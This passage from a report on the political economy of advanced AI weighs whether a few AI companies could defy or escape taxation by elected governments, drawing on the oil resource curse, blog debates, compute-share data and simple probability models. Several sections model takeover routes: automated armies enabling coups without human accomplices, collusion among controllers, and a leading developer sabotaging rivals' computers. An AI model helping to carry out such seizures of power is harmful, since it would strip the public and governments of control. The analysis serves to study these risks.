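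Fear of revolution may also be only part of the reason elites extended the vote. Carvalho mentions other economists who think competition within the elite played a role. If rival factions extended the vote because each hoped to gain from it, several controllers might be much better for the public than one. Some of them could want voters as allies, provided that votes still helped decide who won.

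### What happened in countries with oil

No country has yet lived off AI, so this argument draws on several that have lived off oil. The idea behind the resource curse goes back to 1970, when the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, meaning one that receives large rents from abroad. He observed that such a government is freer to bribe pressure groups and to use force against dissidents. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

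Michael Ross published the best-known statistical test of the idea in 2001. Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he found that states more reliant on oil exports tended to have more authoritarian governments, even outside the Middle East. Such comparisons can mislead, because oil countries differ from others in many ways. For example, a researcher might wrongly attribute a country's powerful monarchy to oil when the monarchy existed long before anyone drilled there.

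Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past over long periods. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results even pointed to a benefit for democracy.

The political scientists Smith and Waldner reviewed several dozen of these studies in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Most published research reports a curse, but they found that many early studies measured oil wealth badly, and that few studies of any period convincingly address the possibility that something else explains both oil dependence and autocracy. Some credible studies find no effect, or find one only under certain conditions. For instance, the curse may have existed only after oil prices jumped in the 1970s.

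The pattern also varies by region. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed firmly autocratic. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy and then stalled, and Southeast Asia has clear examples of both democracy and lasting dictatorship. Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect survivorship bias, which arises when a sample includes only the cases that lasted. When they correct for it, they no longer find evidence of a curse.

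The economic record is also mixed. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over the four decades before 2009, but he finds the variation more interesting than the average. Nigeria and Venezuela did badly, while Norway and Botswana did well.

Norway had advantages that few oil countries share. It had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, and by the time it found oil it had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. The book also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided this decline. This finding is hard to reconcile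 with Smith and Waldner's doubts about a general curse, but both pairs of researchers find that a country's existing institutions greatly affect what oil does to it.

A comparison of two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, bears more directly on the number of controllers. It comes from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length. Between 1995 and 2014 each country received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

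Both countries had one ruler and similar resource income, so neither factor explains why Omani children did so much better. Eibl and Hertog argue that ruling elites provide welfare in response to threats they see to their own survival, and otherwise tend to enrich themselves. Two countries can't prove a theory, but the comparison fits the claim that leverage matters more than the number of controllers. It also shows that a single ruler with plenty of oil money will sometimes pay for a good health service.

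### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Even if researchers agreed about oil, an AI state might behave differently. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross reports the economist Hazem Beblawi's stricter definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rents, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people take part in producing it. An AI economy would fit the last condition very well but the others only partly.

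In many oil countries the government owns the oil, so it receives the income directly. AI companies would earn the income, and the state would have to tax it. The parliament that wants half of five companies' profits is therefore in a weaker position than a government with a national oil company. Its country might never become a rentier state, because the companies might keep the rents. A country with no AI companies of its own would have no rents and would soon collect little tax from wages.

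An oil state can also sell to other countries full of people who work and earn, whatever happens to its own population. If AI replaced workers everywhere, companies would need other customers. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that they could trade land, energy, chips and robots with each other and with governments, to serve whatever goals their owners had. The history of oil provides no test of whether such an economy could last.

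Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop other industries, and a ruler also needs people to drill for it, run the ministries and guard the palace. AI might remove all of these limits. The evidence for a general oil curse is weak, but that is only mildly reassuring, because every oil government in the data still depended on many people. The Shah of Iran's oil money meant he could do without his citizens' taxes, but he still needed soldiers who would fight for him. As the sociologist Theda Skocpol observed, he did not rule in alliance with any independent social class, and a revolution overthrew him in 1979.

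## The view that governments will go on collecting taxes

An automated army would not desert an elected government, just as it would not have deserted the Shah, so some writers think such a government could go on taxing the five companies much as it does now.

Paul Christiano made this case in 2023, in the comments under a blog post called *The benevolence of the butcher*. The title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The post imagines that about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, and could trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income, but the post argues that this would rely on the owners' kindness, because nobody else would have any leverage over them.

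Christiano accepts most of the economic argument. He thinks machines will eventually do anything a person can do, for less than it costs to keep a person alive. He doubts that countries will ban them, because any country that did would fall behind. But he thinks governments will go on collecting taxes. States already do this by threatening force, so they don't depend on companies' goodwill. A state could also own some of the machines and get income from them without the threat. He answers the worry that the state itself might stop caring about people by noting that citizens of a democracy can vote.

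Christiano also considers what would happen if the owners left everyone else to fend for themselves. The rest of humanity would still have land, mines and power stations, and could build its own AI a little later. The owners could keep their monopoly only by taking those resources, so he regards the scenario as a violent takeover rather than a peaceful withdrawal. A state would hardly let a company seize its mines, though it might let one stop trading with the public.

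### What the owners have on paper

The post's author dismisses one plan for giving the public a stake in AI because shares are "just pieces of paper". Christiano thinks this is just as true of a billionaire's shares. Almost everything an owner has is legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will side with her in a dispute. If a stranger walked into one of Alder's data centres and started giving orders, Alder's founder would call the police. She might have her own guards, but they obey her for much the same reasons that people once obeyed kings. If the law stopped working, other people could take the data centre, and Christiano sees no particular reason to expect the old owners to win.

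He also doubts that people lose power as soon as others can manage without them. Many shareholders do no work in the factories they own, so by that reasoning the workers should have taken the factories long ago. He grants that managers and experts have gained some of the owners' power, but he sees no sign that the owners' formal control is disappearing. He thinks American democracy is reasonably likely to collapse at some point, but not because workers' share of national income might fall from about 60% to nothing.

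These comparisons show that a legal right can last long after its holder has stopped being useful. They are less reassuring about a world where nobody is useful. A shareholder who never visits her factory keeps it because judges, clerks and police officers uphold her title. The state needs these people now, but with AI it might not.

Christiano expects obedient AI to strengthen formal authority, because a well-built machine would do what its designer intended more reliably than people do what they have promised. A company would get workers who never steal, and a government would get tax inspectors who never take bribes or deliberately lose files. The company formally controls its assets, and the government formally controls the army and has the power to tax. Christiano sees no reason why reliable machines should help the company more than the government. He even thinks that a democracy whose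 citizens did no work would be more stable than past monarchies, because it has a better way to settle who rules next and fewer rivals with a plausible claim to power.

This symmetry depends on whose instructions the machines follow. Suppose the tax office rents its AI inspectors from Alder. Parliament has formal authority over them, but Alder trained them, and if they put Alder's rules above the tax office's, they may not examine Alder's accounts closely. For the same reason, Scott Alexander has suggested that governments should decide early whom AI systems obey in a conflict.

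### An army with no one to inform on it

Christiano considers whether the companies could overthrow the government instead of paying taxes. He compares them with today's defence contractors, which could in theory equip a private army and take over the United States but are nowhere near able to do so. He thinks the federal government would get involved if Elon Musk began to build thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes, and would watch him far more closely if it believed the tanks could conquer the country.

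One commenter replied that a private army is difficult to raise today because its organiser has to recruit many people in secret, and any of them might go to the FBI. A machine army would have no informers, and one person in full control of it could seize power as the generals did in Myanmar, without worrying that the police would find out beforehand or that the public would refuse to go along afterwards. Forethought's later report on coups also focuses on how AI could remove the need for human accomplices.

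Christiano had already conceded much of this. He agrees that AI could make large-scale law-breaking easier to organise, that the possibility of a revolt is an important check on governments today, and that AI products are harder for armies to verify than physical weapons. He thinks institutions would find this last problem hard to solve even if AI systems do what their makers intend.

But he thinks governments also have the right and the motive to prevent private armies, so secrecy isn't the only thing that stops them. He asked the commenter whether the defence establishment would fail to realise that an automated private army was possible, be unable to monitor companies well enough to notice one, or lack the political power to impose safeguards.

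Each of these failures seems fairly unlikely if a company builds its own tanks. Tanks take up a lot of space, and a factory that makes thousands of them needs steel and electricity from suppliers who would notice the purchases. Monitoring is harder if the company sells its tanks to the army. The army can count them, but it can't easily tell whose commands they would follow in a crisis.

The commenter replied that private contractors had been a bad example, and that the greater danger was an army the government already commanded. In his story, the American armed forces have automated as hastily as the army in Forethought's scenario. A president then loses an election, alleges fraud and attempts a coup with only a few loyalists. The commenter thought this unlikely in any particular country, but worried that it might happen in one or two countries within about 15 years.

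Christiano's argument about the tanks doesn't help here, since the officials who ought to intervene work for the man attempting the coup. His more general answer is that countries would have to write down checks that they now have without writing them down. For example, a conscript may hesitate before shooting his neighbours even if no constitution says he may, but somebody would have to decide whether a robot should. Christiano thinks a society could manage this if it took enough care. He could be right, and the commenter could still be right to worry that a government in a hurry wouldn't.

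The post's author expected a slower decline. A robot maker might see little point in paying a tax just so that citizens could spend the money on its robots. Elections and courts might survive for a while out of habit, until the people in charge gradually learned how much they could get away with.

Christiano replied that kings had no physical hold over their subjects either, yet often kept power for a long time. The author answered that kings needed the trust of their lords, who sometimes removed a king who lost it, and that feudalism crumbled once industry and firearms had made it obsolete. Neither tried to estimate how long institutions might last after the reasons for them had gone. If the five companies went on obeying the parliament out of habit for fifty years, it would have time to collect the tax and put the money somewhere safe, but five years might not be long enough to pass the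 law.

Christiano thinks the United States taxes capital gains inefficiently and in a way that is unlikely to raise much money. He doubts that tax policy will change enough until it absolutely has to.

### Why the companies might prefer a parliament to each other

Christiano mostly considers what companies could do to a state, while Scott Alexander, in his reply to L Rudolf L on Astral Codex Ten, also considers whether they could agree to do it. He suggests that power might be so widely spread that nobody could assemble "a coalition of 51% of powerful actors" to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. Power might be divided among several big AI companies in a stalemate, or among many smaller institutions using open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. The government might also control so many AI systems that no coalition would dare attack it.

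Suppose that Alder's founder invites the other four companies to join her in getting rid of parliament. Birch's founder would keep the half of his profits that parliament now taxes away. But Alder might turn out to be the strongest of the five, and no court would be left to stop it from taking everything he has. He might reasonably prefer to keep parliament and go on paying the tax.

If the government survives, Alexander expects democracy to continue and voters to become more supportive of taxing wealth. Many voters oppose wealth taxes today because they think capitalism drives growth, but they might be less generous to immortal billionaires who no longer work. Alexander draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's comparison between the rate of return on wealth and the growth rate of the economy. If taxes push the return below the growth rate, existing fortunes shrink as a share of the economy.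 For example, a fortune that grows by 20% a year after tax, in an economy that grows by 30%, loses more than half of its share in ten years. Alexander thinks that high enough taxes would eventually make everyone equal, and he calls this whole outcome "pretty likely".

People disagree about whether voters would change their minds. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post from July 2026, predicts that massive redistribution will remain politically unacceptable. A reader replied that people defend inequality because they think it rewards hard work, or because they hope to become rich themselves. Neither reason would make much sense if AI did all the work. The reader is probably right about the reasons, but people can hold political opinions long after the reasons for them have gone.

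In January 2026, Alexander still thought oligarchs were unlikely to end up with everything. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes that outcome as "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and plenty for everyone. The essay is a half-joking attempt to stop well-off people in Silicon Valley from worrying about their future rank. It gives no probability and little new reason to share his view.

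### One, five or eleven controllers

A stalemate protects the state only if defying it takes a majority and most controllers are unwilling. The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate what happens when either condition fails. It gives the chance that enough controllers are willing to defy the state, assuming they have equal power and decide independently.

| Number of controllers | Each 20% willing, majority required | Each 60% willing, majority required | Each 20% willing, one is enough | Each 60% willing, one is enough |
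|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68% | 67% | 99% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 75% | 91% | over 99.9% |

The 5.8% is the chance that at least three of the five controllers are willing. There are ten ways for exactly three to be willing, each with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512%, which makes 5.12% in all. Adding the chances that exactly four or all five are willing, 0.64% and 0.03%, gives about 5.8%.

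More controllers make the state safer in the first column of percentages, because when each controller is probably unwilling to disobey, a majority is rarely willing. In the second column, where each is probably willing, more controllers make the state less safe. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern for juries in 1785. A larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict if each juror is more likely than not to be right, and less likely to if each is more likely than not to be wrong. So Alexander's argument works if most controllers would rather obey, but it can't explain why they would.

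The state does worse in the last two columns, where one controller can defy it alone. Which columns apply depends on how the tax claim might fail. Seizing the state probably takes most of the available power, as Alexander assumes. A single company might be able to refuse to pay, if it could keep the bailiffs out. One company may also be enough to erode the tax claim, since the other four can usually use a loophole that Cedar's lawyers successfully defend in court.

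A single refusal would do less damage than a coup, however. Suppose that each of five companies owes a fifth of the tax, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 67%, but on average parliament loses only a fifth of the money, and the chance that it loses everything is about 0.03%. If one company owed the whole tax, parliament would also lose a fifth on average, but it would have a 20% chance of getting nothing. A treasury could plan for a likely partial loss much more easily than for a possible total loss, provided the other companies kept paying after they saw one get away with refusing.

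The government's own AI could also change the result. Suppose it has as much power as two of the companies combined. A coalition then needs four of the five companies to hold a majority of the total power. If each company is 20% willing, the chance that at least four are willing falls to 0.7%. Even if each is 60% willing, the chance is about 34%, half of what it was without the government's AI. This assumes that the government's systems obey the government, and that the government still answers to voters.

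Real companies would not have equal power, either. If Alder had 60% of the power and the others had 10% each, Alder would have a majority by itself. The state would then face the same 20% risk as with one controller, however many companies were registered.

Companies and governments would also face the question more than once, so a state that survives its first dispute with the companies could still lose a later one. If the five controllers decided afresh every year, a 5.8% risk each year would add up to about 45% over ten years. For a single controller, the ten-year risk would be 89%. Owners probably don't change their minds that freely, so the real increase would be smaller.

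### What happens if they collude

The least realistic part of the example is its assumption that the controllers decide independently. Parliament's tax bill would reach all five companies on the same day. If it were harsh enough to raise each owner's chance of being willing from 20% to 60%, the chance of a willing majority would rise from 5.8% to 68%. The owners might also ask AI systems for advice, and if three of them asked copies of the same model, they might well get the same answer.

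If the five companies always acted together, they would amount to one controller, and the risk that a majority rebels would go back up to 20%. But if one rebel is enough, acting together would lower the risk from 67% to 20%, because the state would face one possible rebel instead of five.

Collusion is more dangerous when willing controllers can recruit unwilling ones. Suppose that any two willing companies can bribe or threaten a third into joining them. Two willing companies are then enough to form a three-company majority, and the chance of that is 26%, already higher than for a single controller. If one willing company can bring in two others, the majority requirement offers no protection, and the chance rises to 67%.

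A stalemate therefore depends on such deals being difficult. Birch's founder was reluctant to join Alder because nobody could make Alder keep its promises. No court will enforce a contract to abolish the courts. AI might make such deals easier. If two companies could inspect each other's systems and check that both would honour an agreement to divide the country, they would have less need to trust each other. This makes Christiano's concession that AI could help people break the law together a problem for Alexander's argument too. Christiano expects the police to have to deal with such cooperation.

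### Whether law and property would survive

Christiano and Alexander suppose that laws passed by a parliament will still have force. The epilogue to *AI 2040: Plan A* goes further, describing a future in which people hold permanent legal claims to distant galaxies. They can sell these claims, so the rich end up with many of them. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to this inequality but accepts, for the sake of argument, that the claims would hold. It notes that some people reject that premise because they don't expect property rights to survive the arrival of advanced AI.

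Their doubts are easy to understand. When technology has shifted power, new elites have often displaced old ones, as industrialists displaced landed aristocrats. States have also sometimes confiscated property when no such shift was under way. If AI greatly speeds up history, several centuries' worth of coups and confiscations might happen in a few years, and it would be surprising if company shares were unaffected.

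But a collapse of property rights would be worse for shareholders than for the treasury. To take half of five companies' profits, a parliament has to be stronger than the owners, but the owners' rights against it don't have to be secure. If those rights collapse because a strong, elected government confiscates the companies, the public might get more than half, whereas if they collapse because the government is weak, the tax disappears together with the shares. Whether the public gets a share therefore depends on whether an elected parliament still commands the robots.

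The best reason to think governments would go on collecting taxes, at least for a while, is that AI companies already instruct their models roughly as an employer would instruct a good remote worker. They tell the models to help customers, obey the law and leave some decisions to the company. If progress is fast, there may be little time to replace these instructions before the models become far more capable than people. An executive who wanted to replace them secretly would have to get the change past the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government. The executive would also risk prison when he could become extremely rich legally. Most owners and politicians have benefited from the existing order, so they might use obedient AI to preserve it.

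The argument works better against a takeover by one ambitious executive than against an open agreement among committee members. If the government joins the committee that decides what the models may do, no single member can easily take over. But the members could still agree to respect only one another's wealth, and they wouldn't need to hide that agreement from each other.

Law and property could also survive without doing the public much good. A reader of the July 2026 post argued that "Property is power", because the rich can use their money to get laws that make them richer. The post's author gives an example from Russia after the Soviet Union fell. Ordinary Russians received legal title to shares in state companies, most of them sold their shares cheaply, as the law allowed, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

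Similarly, the fear that might keep five rival companies loyal to a parliament gives them a reason to pay for judges and police, who protect each company from the other four, but not for pensions. Courts for five companies would cost far less than half of their profits.

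## How many controllers there are likely to be

So far, this report has used five invented companies to represent the AI industry. About five real companies could claim to build the most capable AI in 2026. They are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. All are American.

Researchers can measure how far apart AI companies are today, though not who will control AI that doesn't exist yet. The gap matters because a company seven weeks ahead of its rivals has much less chance of overpowering them than one two years ahead.

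### A lead of about seven weeks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines over 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has held the lead for 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

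Those figures are for individual models, though, and a company keeps its lead when its new model overtakes its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 and its o1 for the next 98, so the company stayed ahead for over six months. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also had the best model throughout the year to June 2026, except for about three weeks in late 2025 when Google led.

OpenAI led for a long time, but by very little. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scores 161.3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 less than seven weeks later, and it scores 161.0. Each score is uncertain by several points, so Anthropic's model may be the better one. On a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic was first in September, OpenAI second and Meta third.

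Release dates leave out the months of internal use before a model goes on sale. A high score also does not show how many copies of a model its developer can run, which depends on its supply of chips.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Only Google and Meta are also among the five leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

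The table shows how much computing power each developer used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of the information about owners comes from its *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Estimated use (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
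| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

An owner and a user can both claim to control the same chips. Suppose Amazon wants to switch off the machines that run Anthropic's models because of a dispute over money. Anthropic keeps control if a court can stop Amazon; otherwise Amazon decides, at least until Anthropic finds other chips. Counting the five largest owners as well as the five developers gives eight companies, because two are both.

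The five developers are fairly equal in size. Economists sometimes measure concentration by squaring each company's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Five equal companies would score 5, while one company with 96% of the chips and four with 1% each would score about 1.1. The five developers score 4.5, so by this measure none of them dominates.

The five developers may not stay so equal. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by a staff member at Epoch AI, estimates that together they use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. If the two had 20% of the total and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.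 After that, they could only grow as fast as the world makes chips.

Customers can also become rivals, or the reverse. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX still develops its own models, but now also earns money when a competitor does well.

### The people with the votes

A very small number of people can control a company with millions of shareholders. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority of them is enough, four founders can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters.

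But a separate trust, with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders lose their special share.

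Founders have kept control at other companies too. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, Elon Musk does at SpaceX, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half at Google's parent company. With Anthropic's seven, that makes eleven people in four companies. OpenAI is different because a non-profit foundation appoints its board. Eleven is well within Kokotajlo's guess of one to a hundred people in charge.

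Votes don't always settle who controls a company, though. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were off the board. The staff won because OpenAI could not have carried on without them. If AI did their work, a threat to leave would give them little leverage. Formal votes might then be a better guide to who is in charge than they are now, or a worse one if the person who could give orders to the AI ignored the board.

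### Two countries, far apart

Counting states instead of companies gives a smaller number. Every model that has topped the capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Those figures seem to cover models up to the end of 2025, but the gap was similar in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, has nearly the same score as a model Google released six months earlier.

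China is much further behind in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applied to countries, the concentration measure that gave 4.5 companies gives just under two.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and China has trouble replacing them. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Smugglers make up some of the difference. By the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power.

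Epoch AI notes that a count of chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. But the host country could cut off access to those chips in a crisis. China's own chips would then matter more, even if they were worse.

National figures also can't show whether a government controls the chips on its territory. The American government has legal authority over most of the world's AI computing power, but five companies and their suppliers currently decide what to do with nearly all of it.

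### Why the number might fall

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion to train equally good models. If one has 100 million customers and the other 10 million, training costs the larger company $100 per customer and the smaller one $1,000. The larger company can charge less, or spend more on its next model, until its rival gives up.

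The cost of competing has also risen quickly. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown by 4.1 times per year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. If both trends continued, the price of a leading training run would roughly triple every year, and a company that could barely afford one in 2026 would need about thirty times as much in 2029. Eventually even the largest companies would have to stop, and a few might merge to share the cost.

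Money may not be enough for a newcomer. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand their computing power, because manufacturers need years to add capacity. A company without chips would have to outbid competitors with long-standing contracts. It would also need data centres to house them, and Anthropic has warned investors that opposition to new data centres is becoming better organised.

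AI might also remove a limit on the size of companies. Large companies are hard to run because departments fight over budgets and managers hear about problems too late. A company staffed by copies of one model might have far less of this trouble. It could then keep growing well past the size at which a human company becomes too clumsy to compete.

A government could reduce the number of controllers faster than any market could by merging the leading AI projects for security reasons, as Forethought fears. One person or several hundred might then be in charge, depending on how the law set up the merged project.

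### Why it might not

Technical secrets are hard to keep while people do the research, because every researcher who changes companies takes along some knowledge of what worked. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and when Meta fell behind in 2025, it offered top researchers enormous pay to join. If AI systems did the research, rivals could not hire those systems away, though they might steal them.

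Companies can also learn from models that others give away. Several developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' parameters, known as weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the models. Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

Other tests show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of whether models understand IKEA furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The tests measure different skills, so the later, larger figures don't prove that the gap is growing.

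Someone who downloads an open-weight model can control it, but she doesn't control the most capable AI. Her model is several months out of date, and she can only run as many copies as she has chips for. How much power it gives her depends on how fast models improve. If they improved slowly, her model would be nearly as good as the newest one, and millions of people could have one like it, but if they improved very fast, it might be useless against the newest one.

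An older model can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. So the number of people who could cause serious damage may be far larger than the number of controllers.

Governments can also keep the number of controllers up by blocking mergers or breaking up companies. But a government that fears a foreign rival may prefer one strong national company to five weaker ones. Rivalry between states keeps the number up more dependably, because a country that doesn't trust American companies has a reason to pay for its own AI, even if it is worse and costs more.

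These forces have been effective so far. The leading companies were closer together in 2026 than in 2023, even though computing bills were far larger.

### How three months could become thirty

All of this could change if AI takes over AI research. Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch, and in January Alder's AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times as fast. Birch's AI reaches the same point in April. By then Alder has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace, so its lead has grown from three months to thirty, about the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

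From April on, both companies do research ten times as fast. Birch is still three months behind, but that now amounts to thirty months of progress at the old pace. If the speed-up arrives gradually, the gap takes longer to open but ends up the same size. If Alder's AI later makes research a hundred times as fast, the gap widens again until Birch reaches that speed too.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the real gaps. It assumes that each follower stays equally far behind on the calendar.

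| Follower | Lag now | Lag in ordinary progress if research doubles in speed | Lag in ordinary progress if research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rival company | 7 weeks | 14 weeks | 16 months |
| Best open-weight model | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| Best Chinese model | 7 months | 14 months | 70 months |

Doubling the speed of research would change the situation rather little, so the argument for a single winner depends on a very large speed-up. That would probably be hard to achieve, because researchers need to run experiments as well as think of them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development in 2025, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. Suppose that half of the time in a research project goes to experiments that AI can't speed up. Even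 if AI did everything else instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the project's total time by nine tenths.

Training is slow as well. If a new model takes three months to train, a company with a three-month lead can complete only one round of improvement before its rival starts. Better algorithms might shorten training, and a model might learn new skills without a full retraining. But new chips and power stations will take months or years to arrive, at least until robots build them.

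Birch might also stay less than three months behind. It could copy Alder's methods, hire its staff or buy access to its models. Alder can prevent such purchases by keeping its best AI for itself, but it would lose income it may need to pay for chips.

AI companies take the possibility of a speed-up seriously. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", or have AI improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A prospectus is good evidence of what a company is trying to do, but not of how much faster the research has become.

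Up to June 2026, the leading companies were still very close. If one of them already had a large speed-up that its rivals lacked, its lead should have grown, so the short leads are some evidence against a runaway winner so far. This evidence is weak because the companies may all have sped up together, they may have kept their best models private, or the large effects may only have begun later. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do nearly all of the research.

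### Whether the leader could finish off its rivals

Even a developer with a thirty-month lead will still have rivals unless it uses that time to stop them from catching up, for instance by sabotaging their computers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this with a simple model of two AI systems that seek power for themselves, and the same arithmetic applies to two companies whose AI obeys them.

In the model, the leader begins to prepare an attack as soon as it can, and the follower does the same with a defence. The attack permanently disables the follower unless the defence is ready. So only one survives if

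attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose Alder needs 60 days to prepare an attack. Birch reaches the same level 20 days after Alder and needs 30 days to prepare a defence, so it is ready on day 50 and survives. If Birch had been 45 days behind, it would have been ready on day 75, 15 days too late. A follower therefore has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by at least as many days as it is behind.

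Faster AI makes things worse for Birch. Suppose better AI cuts both preparation times to a tenth, while Birch remains 20 days behind. Alder can now attack on day 6, but Birch's defence won't be ready until day 23. Birch survived the same lag in the slower version. In an example where lags last months but attacks and defences take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a probability of at least 92% that only one survives. They chose the inputs to show how the model works, so the figure isn't a forecast.

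A company can perhaps break into a rival's computers in a week, but it would probably need years to buy up most of the world's chips or to win enough political influence to ban its competitors, so Birch would have plenty of time to respond to those attacks. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes it easier to break into computers or to protect them, and nobody knows which will be easier when both sides have AI far better than today's.

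The model also has only two players and doesn't let them make deals. In a world with more players, a leader that could defeat any one rival might still lose to several together. OpenAI used the most computing power of the five developers in 2025, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined used about 60% more. Rivals who see one company pulling away have a strong reason to join forces while they still can. European states joined forces many times against whichever state came closest to dominating the continent, and several great powers survived for centuries as a result.

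Such an alliance takes time to form, and its members have to notice the danger. If Alder hides its progress and the decisive stage lasts a few weeks, the others may find out too late. If that stage lasts several years, they will probably find out in time. Since the leading companies are closely matched and a tenfold speed-up is still an assumption, several controllers seem more likely than one, at least among companies.

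A single winner is easier to imagine among states than among companies. The five American companies are only weeks apart, but China is seven months behind them. If the American government took command of all five, it could pool their research and direct most of the world's AI chips against China. China would have good reason to expect this and to act before the gap grew. It also has nuclear weapons, which would remain a threat unless America's lead in AI produced a way to stop them.

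## Whether the controllers could defy a government

The American government would start from a strong position if it wanted to command the five leading AI companies, or only to tax them. All five are American, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Most other governments have much weaker ways to compel the companies, and advanced AI could change how well any government's methods work.

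### What a state can do to a company that won't pay

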